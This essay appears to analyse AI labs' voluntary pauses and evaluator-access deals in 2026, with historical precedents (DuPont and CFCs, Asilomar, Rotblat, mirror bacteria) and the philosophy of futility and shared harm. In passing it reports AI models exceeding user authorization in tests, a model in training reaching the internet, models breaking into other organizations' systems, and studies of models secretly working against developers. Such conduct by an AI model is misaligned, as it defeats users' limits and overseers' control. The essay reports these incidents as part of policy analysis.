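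The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 is harder to classify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized. No escape forced OpenAI to act, but customers also don't want agents that exceed their instructions, so the model was partly just a faulty product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

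### Delays that nobody forced

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

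If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay in 2025.

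But only pretraining stopped, so Anthropic could presumably keep refining its existing models and working out how to build the next one. As part of the safety work, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which should protect its trade secrets as well as the public. Since projects often run late, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November.

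Moving staff may have been the bigger sacrifice. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic would probably have kept its senior people where they were if it had only wanted good publicity.

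Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. This delayed some launches.

Under its new waiting period, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* contrasts this with the much longer 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. If such a model came along every 90 days, Anthropic's researchers would have to do without the latest one for this research about 16% of the time. A 60-day rule would raise that to two-thirds, and under a 90-day rule they would always be a generation behind.

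The collective-action defense predicts this kind of gap between what a lab does alone and what it would do with its rivals, but a lab that simply disliked waiting would also choose the shorter period. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow longer.

| What the lab did | When | How long | What prompted it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | August 2026 | Two weeks; largest run on hold until August 28 | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | No figure given |
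| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | "Real", according to OpenAI, but no figure |
| OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | One release |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | November to January | At least six weeks | Chosen in advance | Almost half of a three-month lead |
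| Anthropic held back new models from general release | Fall 2026 | Until its classifiers improve | Inadequate protection against misuse | Some late launches |
| Anthropic barred new models from capabilities research | Announced November 30 | 14 days per model | Chosen in advance | Small |

Anthropic's six-week delay probably goes further than its own policy requires. Version 3.0 of that policy would have let the company continue without the delay if a lead of a few months doesn't count as significant.

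### Who filled the gap

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into a training pause that OpenAI had not yet disclosed. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, the day OpenAI resumed training. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four releases in roughly seven weeks, a slightly slower pace than Freedom Bunker's dates imply. Neon replaced Argon, which was less than two months old.

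Yet no rival pulled clearly ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the company's new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims only third place on a broad index of AI capabilities. Companies choose the tests they advertise, and the blogger thezvi still preferred Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so the top labs were probably close together.

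A short pause seems to set a lab back less than the AI leaders suggest. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and a release, and was still among the leading labs in November. That makes the pause a less impressive sacrifice and weakens the excuse for not pausing a little longer.

It is harder to judge from these cases whether stopping is futile. New models kept appearing while OpenAI paused, as we would expect if stopping were futile. But Google had almost certainly begun training Argon before September 20, so its release doesn't show how Google reacted. Some of the restraint also had a benefit that no rival could cancel. Nobody else was going to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so holding it back kept an agent that exceeded its instructions off customers' computers.

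A better test would look at what rivals did with their own training runs. OpenAI seems to have accidentally created part of such a test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the pause by September 25 and resumed on October 1, but didn't announce that it had resumed until October 23. For about three weeks, rivals that relied on public information had reason to think OpenAI was still holding its best models back. If any of them offered to do the same, they did so privately. They may have known from private contacts that OpenAI had resumed, and outsiders can't see whether any of them trained more slowly in October.

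Even if several labs had slowed down together, they might not have been responding to one another. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Companies that have had similar incidents may tighten their controls at the same time, regardless of what their rivals do. Meta's delay of a Muse model may be an example, since Zuckerberg mentioned it while playing down the need for a general slowdown.

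By early December no rival appeared to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though they had had only a few days to respond. In November, the loop Amodei wants to slow seemed to be speeding up. Constantin reports that the day before his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters, but it doesn't seem to have adopted a waiting period.

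### Employee-like access

Rivals were quicker to match a promise about evaluators. On September 12, Altman matched Amodei's offer of employee-like access within hours. This was easier than it looked, because OpenAI had already tried a small version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher inside the company from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary.

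Turning the September promises into contracts took longer. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

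Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier came from this arrangement. A company that wanted to keep its speed secret wouldn't have welcomed it, and labs that agreed to limit their pace would need this kind of figure from one another. METR might also be able to check whether Anthropic's six-week delay slowed anything down.

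OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

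These are serious evaluators, and between them they can see unreleased models, training data and source code. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their pilots are short, that they can't see the company's Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo has six people for four months. They may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can also keep some of the evidence for Apollo's conclusions out of its public reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

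Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see these terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their view. OpenAI described the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention what Altman had said on September 12. It also called them a first phase, so it may still keep his promise.

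OpenAI followed its rival's example but gave somewhat less, as did most of the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment. thezvi argues that neither lab has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to hide, but that Anthropic has come much closer.

OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores over time, although it considered them commercially sensitive. The scores could help rivals judge how fast OpenAI is progressing, but OpenAI measured them itself, whereas METR's staff worked from Anthropic's internal data and interviews.

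### What investors made of it

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 after selling shares at $83 each. It raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Eleven days later, it announced that its next model would be late.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, after dropping below $83 the week before. This case doesn't support a leader's claim that investors won't let him slow down, because the shares should have fallen if investors punish any lab that does. But one day's trading in a new stock is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding to something else, perhaps even to the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

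The timing makes the delay a little less impressive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after the listing. Announcing it while the company was still selling the shares would have put more money at risk, although securities law restricts what a company can say at that stage.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. It released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's debut, with token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The release looks like ordinary competition for customers, and few investors would buy in at that valuation if they expected the company to stop advancing.

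But raising money doesn't prove that a lab intends to race. The chips that train new models can also run existing ones for customers, and safety research needs computing power too. Orders for chips and data centers would reveal more about a lab's plans, especially if it kept buying enough for much larger training runs while asking for a law to limit them. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, which should give outsiders a rough idea of whether its research spending slows when its training does.

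## Earlier cases: industries and scientists that asked for limits on themselves

The chemical company DuPont asked governments to limit its own product long before Anthropic did. In September 1986 it called for a worldwide limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases it sold for refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. DuPont wrote that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", which is much the same reason that AI leaders give now. Ten years later the United States had stopped making CFCs.

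Scientists have also held back from their work on genetic engineering, the atomic bomb and mirror-image bacteria. In each case, we can compare what people said would make them stop with what they did.

### DuPont's thirteen-year promise

In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The company promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

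That promise depended on evidence, not on what rivals did. But DuPont didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and for the next eleven years it argued that there was too little. It helped pay for research while asking Congress to wait two or three years for the results. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade association to oppose them. After new reports predicted much less ozone loss, it stopped funding its search for substitutes.

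The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans without waiting for Europe, so the episode is a rough test of the premise that unilateral restraint is futile. Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in 1975, other consumer brands followed, and federal agencies then moved to phase out most of the remaining uses in sprays. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, the kind of loss AI leaders fear. Yet according to DuPont's 1986 statement, total world production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. Some other countries had imposed milder limits, but European companies clearly didn't make up for the whole American cut.

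Other sellers couldn't take over the sales, because American shoppers had stopped buying the product. If one AI lab stops, its customers still want AI and can buy it from someone else. The premise that acting alone is futile is therefore stronger for a lab that withdraws than it was for a country that changed what its people bought.

In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, two DuPont experts calculated that growing production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. One of them also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had previously treated uncertainty about the safe rate of growth as a reason to wait. That September it came out for an international limit and argued that, because nobody could say what rate was safe, it would be prudent to limit emissions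 while research continued.

DuPont also stood to profit. CFCs earned little by then because the industry had too many factories, while the substitutes were forecast to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Few companies could make the substitutes, and DuPont expected its research to give it an advantage. But customers would not pay more while cheap CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed a law to create the market. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager's later remark that chemical companies "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

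Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000. A few months later, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter on March 4, 1988, but wrote that the company stood by its 1975 commitment, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. Then a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont reversed itself (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*) and announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, though it gave the senators no date (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

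DuPont kept its promise and committed to a full phase-out before any treaty required one, but it took thirteen years and a good deal of commercial incentive. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think AI couldn't be safe is as vague as DuPont's about what evidence would trigger it.

The limit held because it bound DuPont's competitors too. Producers were already reporting their output through a trade association, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to a fund to help poorer ones switch. Congress also taxed windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had hoped to sell, so DuPont did not get everything it wanted from the rules it had supported. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such "coalitions of the green and the greedy". If they are right, the possibility that Anthropic might profit from a speed limit justifies reading the bill carefully but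 not rejecting it.

### The geneticists who stopped first

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey tumor virus to other DNA. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg hadn't planned to put it in the bacterium, but he suspended the work because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

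Other researchers carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Yi concludes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that such breakthroughs soon eclipsed Berg's private moratorium.

Berg then tried a joint pause. On July 26, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose technique had caused the alarm. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile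 research.

The letter was far more specific than the AI leaders' statements of September 2026. Its signatories named the experiments they committed to stop and proposed an international meeting early the following year to decide what to do next.

No law backed the moratorium, but *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists observed it universally, though many were dismayed by it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed, with some dissent, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules the following year. For the most dangerous work, the rules called for airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving.

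The pause was fairly easy to join because it covered only some experiments and the meeting was about seven months away. Scientists also had an interest in writing the rules before somebody else did. Once the NIH issued its guidelines, it could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, since it funded the vast majority of the research.

Nobody could have known that everyone complied with the moratorium. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Soviet biologists at the conference had agreed to make bioweapons for their government and "played dumb" about it. Even if that is true, they may not have broken the moratorium, but the other scientists there had no way to find out.

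Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique during the moratorium, and Cohen refused to discuss it when one of their co-authors asked him about it at Asilomar. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the scientists discovered the breach on February 4 and kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

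Genentech instead built an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines didn't restrict, and won the race. Because of the rules, the method that regulators considered safer was also faster, and a good limit on AI might have the same effect.

The feared hazards never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. So we can't know from this case whether voluntary restraint would have lasted if the experiments had proved both dangerous and profitable. In 2004 Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work for newer disputes, such as those over stem cells and modified crops, partly because of the economic interests involved.

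### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944. In a 1985 essay quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using an atomic bomb. AI leaders make a similar argument about authoritarian governments.

Rotblat soon doubted that Germany could build a bomb in time, but he stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Toward the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project long before. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical article, he says he resigned as soon as he found out. He left before Christmas. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

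When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, officials had a thick dossier that portrayed him as a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post about his later peace work. Officials also forbade him to tell the other scientists why he was leaving. His departure is therefore a poor test of whether one person's example can persuade others, because his colleagues didn't know his reasons. Researchers who resign from AI labs today can usually explain theirs in public.

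Rotblat's departure didn't stop the United States from building the bomb and using it the following August. Most of his colleagues stayed even though Germany, the original rival, had given up its bomb project, and some officials already saw the Soviet Union as the next rival. The Independent reports that Rotblat had heard an American general say the real purpose of making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

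For AI leaders, the equivalent question is what they would do if China verifiably stopped. Rotblat's only reason for building the bomb was the race with Germany, so he left when that race ended. Amodei has reasons for building AI besides competition. He would probably slow down if China stopped, but nothing he has said suggests he would quit, as Rotblat did.

The Allies also kept racing Germany long after it had stopped competing. Better intelligence could have shown much sooner that Rotblat's reason for staying on the Manhattan Project was gone. This is a reason to check what Chinese labs are doing even if their government won't sign an agreement. Otherwise, American labs could race a rival that is weaker or more cautious than they think.

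### Stopping before the technology exists

Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Scientists worry that immune systems might not recognize it and that it could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. The ability to make them was then at least a decade away, although early work had begun, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024).

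Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to create a mirror cell. She "changed track" the year before the warning, after studying the risks, Common Dreams reports. She gave up a research project but had no product to withdraw. She said, "We have time for the conversation."

Adamala's decision is good evidence that she was sincere, because she stopped before asking anyone else to. It is much weaker evidence about whether restraint can last, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Scientists still disagree about how soon anyone could and whether to impose a moratorium.

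Her timing was the opposite of what Amodei recommends for AI. The biologists wanted to stop before there was a mirror bacterium to study, while he thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. They differ partly because the biologists saw little need for a living mirror bacterium, since chemists can make many mirror-image molecules without one, whereas Amodei expects enormous benefits from the technology he worries about.

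### Why AI is harder

| Case | Competitors | Money at stake | Ease of checking | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Fewer than half a dozen major producers | About $1 billion a year, at low profit | Easy: producers reported their output | Yes, at 5 to 10 times the price |
| Recombinant DNA | Several research groups, then companies | Little in 1974, much more by 1977 | Hard, though one funder dominated | Safer methods; later, artificial genes |
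| Atomic bomb | Germany, then the Soviet Union | A military advantage, not sales | Very hard in wartime | None that promised the same power |
| Mirror bacteria | A few groups doing early work | Little so far | Untested | Mirror-image molecules made without cells |
| Frontier AI | A handful of US labs, plus Chinese ones | Companies worth about $1 trillion or more | Partly possible for training, hard for use inside a lab | Today's models; nothing equally powerful that researchers know is safe |

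Four cases are too few to show how often restraint works, especially since people remember these because somebody held back. But they suggest that the number of competitors isn't the main obstacle to restraint in AI. The CFC industry had about as many major producers as the United States has frontier labs.

Money is a bigger difference. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. DuPont did, but only after its old product had become a poor business and it had another to sell. The AI labs would be limiting a fast-growing business.

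But a pause would cost a lab less than that comparison implies. DuPont had to stop selling CFCs, whereas a lab that paused training could keep selling its existing models. It would lose future growth and perhaps its lead, but not its present income. If every lab paused, none would lose customers to a newer model.

Nobody has developed the AI equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. If Anthropic could build models that were demonstrably safer than its rivals', a law requiring that level of safety would create a market for them, and Anthropic would have a commercial as well as a moral reason to fight for the law. Its rivals would have a reason to catch up on safety, as the other chemical companies did on substitutes. But AI researchers don't yet agree on how to tell whether a very capable model is safe, whereas DuPont's scientists had identified promising chemicals years before the company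 agreed to a limit on CFCs.

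## Moral responsibility when one lab's stopping might change nothing

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Many people admire him for it, but a colleague who stayed because leaving would have changed nothing did not obviously do wrong. Philosophers have argued over this excuse since the 1970s, usually using the examples of weapons research, meat and car exhaust. AI leaders rely on a version of it. Even if one lab can't remove the danger by stopping, that excuses the lab only if it is acceptable to do something harmful because somebody else would do it anyway.

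### George the chemist

*Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) pairs J. J. C. Smart's defense of utilitarianism with Bernard Williams's attack on it. Smart judges an action only by how its consequences affect everyone's welfare.

Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and the strain on his family is harming his small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to another chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research faster.

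According to Williams, a utilitarian must say that George should take the job, and must find the answer obvious, because the research would go more slowly and his family would be better off. Utilitarians have to accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses and his replacement speeds up the research, George is responsible for that too.

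Williams thinks George should refuse. He argues that some commitments are what a person's life is about, and that it is absurd to expect someone to drop one whenever other people's plans change the calculation. Expecting this, he says, is an attack on the person's integrity. He doesn't appeal to a rule against weapons research.

This objection has less force against Amodei than it may seem to, because George would be working for something he opposes, whereas Amodei wants people to build powerful AI and expects great benefits from it. The objection applies better to an engineer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but joins a lab to keep a more reckless engineer out of the job.

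Williams's other example shows that he doesn't ignore consequences. Jim, a traveler in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, but he doesn't think this is obvious.

A careful lab would like to be in Jim's position, but its position is more like George's. Jim would be doing something terrible to prevent something much worse, and he knows that nineteen people will live if he accepts. A lab can only guess how many lives its participation saves, if any.

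Williams also says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Pedro would still be the one who chose to shoot. By the same reasoning, if a lab stopped and its rivals carried on, the rivals would be responsible for what they built. The lab's leader also can't say that his rivals force him to build. They make stopping less useful and more expensive, but he still has a choice.

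George and the AI leaders also differ in how they got into their situations, which Williams warns that such examples leave out. George would be joining someone else's laboratory, whereas Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Amodei all founded or co-founded labs and so helped create the competition they now describe as a trap. This weakens their claim to sympathy, but it doesn't settle what they should do today, since someone who wrongly started a project may still make matters worse by walking away.

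### A small share and a ready replacement

Jonathan Glover examined George's kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His first examples are British arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who works on chemical weapons. He points out that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so if the argument excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse almost anything.

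Glover separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. To show what is wrong with the first claim, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, and on their next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. Every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

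Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A harm can therefore matter morally even when nobody could detect it.

People often say that their own emissions are too small to matter to climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveys the moral principles that might require individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and finds none he can defend. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The Blog of the APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) explains the causal argument that one person's emissions would be responsible for a flood decades later only if they were both necessary and sufficient for it. They are neither, because the flood results from the emissions of a vast number of people.

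Budolfson defends a similar idea, that nobody has to do something that he knows would be both burdensome and futile. This applies only to someone who knows the act would be futile. A driver can be nearly certain that staying at home won't prevent a flood, but the head of a frontier lab can't be nearly so sure that stopping would achieve nothing.

The principle of divisibility implies that each of five equally dangerous labs would cause a fifth of the danger, which is a substantial share. A lab's better excuse is that others would replace it. The principle doesn't answer that excuse, because the villagers would lose just as much if one bandit stayed at home and another took his beans.

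We might answer the argument that one lab's stopping would change nothing by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If every lab stopped, the danger from new models would stop growing. But Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the question has to include the relevant facts. For a scientist deciding whether to take a weapons job, we should ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job *when an equally able person would otherwise take it*. The answer is then much the same as if we had asked about him alone. Leaving those facts out can lead to terrible decisions. A country might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, even though its enemies would keep their weapons and destroy it.

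### Eighty million expected deaths

Some philosophers reply that an act that seems to make no difference may have a small chance of a large effect. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers cases in which many people's acts together produce a bad result though each act alone seems to change nothing. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarizes his answer for what he calls triggering cases. Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, so that one purchase in 25 triggers another order and the rest change nothing. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold therefore has a 1-in-25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens, or one expected death, the same as if he had killed one himself.

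Parfit (1984) makes a similar point about voting in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is ignoring very small chances. He uses an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so if electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to the average American, the expected benefit of the vote to the whole country is $200, which is probably more than it costs to vote.

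This reasoning fails when somebody else would cause the same outcome anyway. If one customer left a chicken on the shelf and another always bought it, the shop would order just as many chickens. The effect of a lab's stopping depends on how likely others are to replace it and how dangerous they would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's work adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths. If the lab stopped and there were a nine-in-ten chance that somebody else would add the same risk, stopping would prevent only 8 million expected deaths.

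| What happens if the lab stops | Expected deaths that others add | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 0 | Prevents 80 million |
| Nine in ten that an equally dangerous lab replaces it | 72 million | Prevents 8 million |
| Nine in ten that a slower lab replaces it, with 20% less added risk because researchers use the extra time | 57.6 million | Prevents 22.4 million |
| Nine in ten that a lab twice as dangerous replaces it | 144 million | Causes 64 million |

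A lab that stops reduces expected deaths if the chance that another lab replaces it, multiplied by how many times as dangerous that lab would be, is less than one. If replacement is 90% likely, the benefit of stopping disappears when the other lab is about 11% more dangerous. If replacement is 50% likely, the other lab would have to be twice as dangerous.

If 80 million expected deaths are at stake, a lab that is 99% sure another would take its place would still prevent 800,000 expected deaths by stopping. The futility premise, that stopping would make almost no difference, therefore becomes a weaker defense as the catastrophe that leaders describe gets worse.

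But nobody knows these numbers to within 11%. The 8 million is a small difference between two very large guesses, so a modest error in either could turn it into a harm. A leader can fairly say that he doesn't know whether stopping would help, but then he can't be confident that continuing does no harm.

The futility premise is more useful to a lab when combined with the influence premise. Being 11% more careful than its rivals would not excuse a lab for adding 80 million expected deaths if nobody would replace it, but if replacement is very likely, a small safety advantage could be enough to justify continuing. The defense then depends on whether the lab is more careful than its rivals and whether its presence speeds them up.

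A slower replacement also gives everyone more time before they face the risk, even if researchers learn nothing from the delay. But people would also wait longer for any benefits of AI, such as new medicines.

A leader who discounts his lab's harms because another lab would cause them anyway must discount its benefits in the same way. Parfit imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm. Somebody else will certainly save J if this person doesn't, but nobody else can save K's arm. Parfit thinks the person should save the arm, because J will live either way. Similarly, if another lab would develop the same medicines a few months later, the lab that develops them first deserves credit only for developing them a few months sooner.

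If a lab's replacement would be just as dangerous and just as useful, replaceability reduces the harm and the benefit of the lab's participation by the same proportion. If building AI does more harm than good, the lab's participation still does net harm, though less of it. For its participation to do more good than harm, the lab has to be better than whoever would take its place.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal to expected consequences in Kagan, Parfit and others. One difficulty is that a customer's chance of triggering an order can be much lower than one would infer from the average. If the shop throws away unsold chickens and orders the same number each week, a single purchase almost never matters. There are far fewer frontier labs than customers, but one lab's stopping might still make little difference if a government responds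 to general alarm about AI and hardly notices whether four labs or five are racing.

### What the labs do together

If the only effects that matter are those of each individual act, people can do something terrible together without any of them doing wrong. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls the reasoning behind this the inefficacy argument. According to this argument, if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives us no reason to avoid the act.

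Derek Parfit rejects the argument that an act can't be wrong if the same harm would have happened without it. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

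This fits the labs better than it fits George. If George takes the job, the other chemist never works on the weapons, so the two don't act together. But the rival labs are already building. If any one of them could cause the disaster alone, each is in the position of X or Y.

Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who clearly isn't to blame, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

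Parfit tests this with another case. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. X alone is the murderer, because if X hadn't poisoned the man, Y wouldn't have killed anyone.

A lab that would stop if the others did might compare itself to Y and argue that only its rivals are responsible, since their stopping would have prevented the harm. The comparison works if the rivals would race no matter what, but it fails if every lab says the same thing. Suppose each of five labs would stop once the other four had. Any four of them could then end the race by stopping, so each lab can blame the other four. Parfit acknowledges that his rule needs more work when there is no single smallest group, and until that work is done,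 it would be a mistake to excuse all five.

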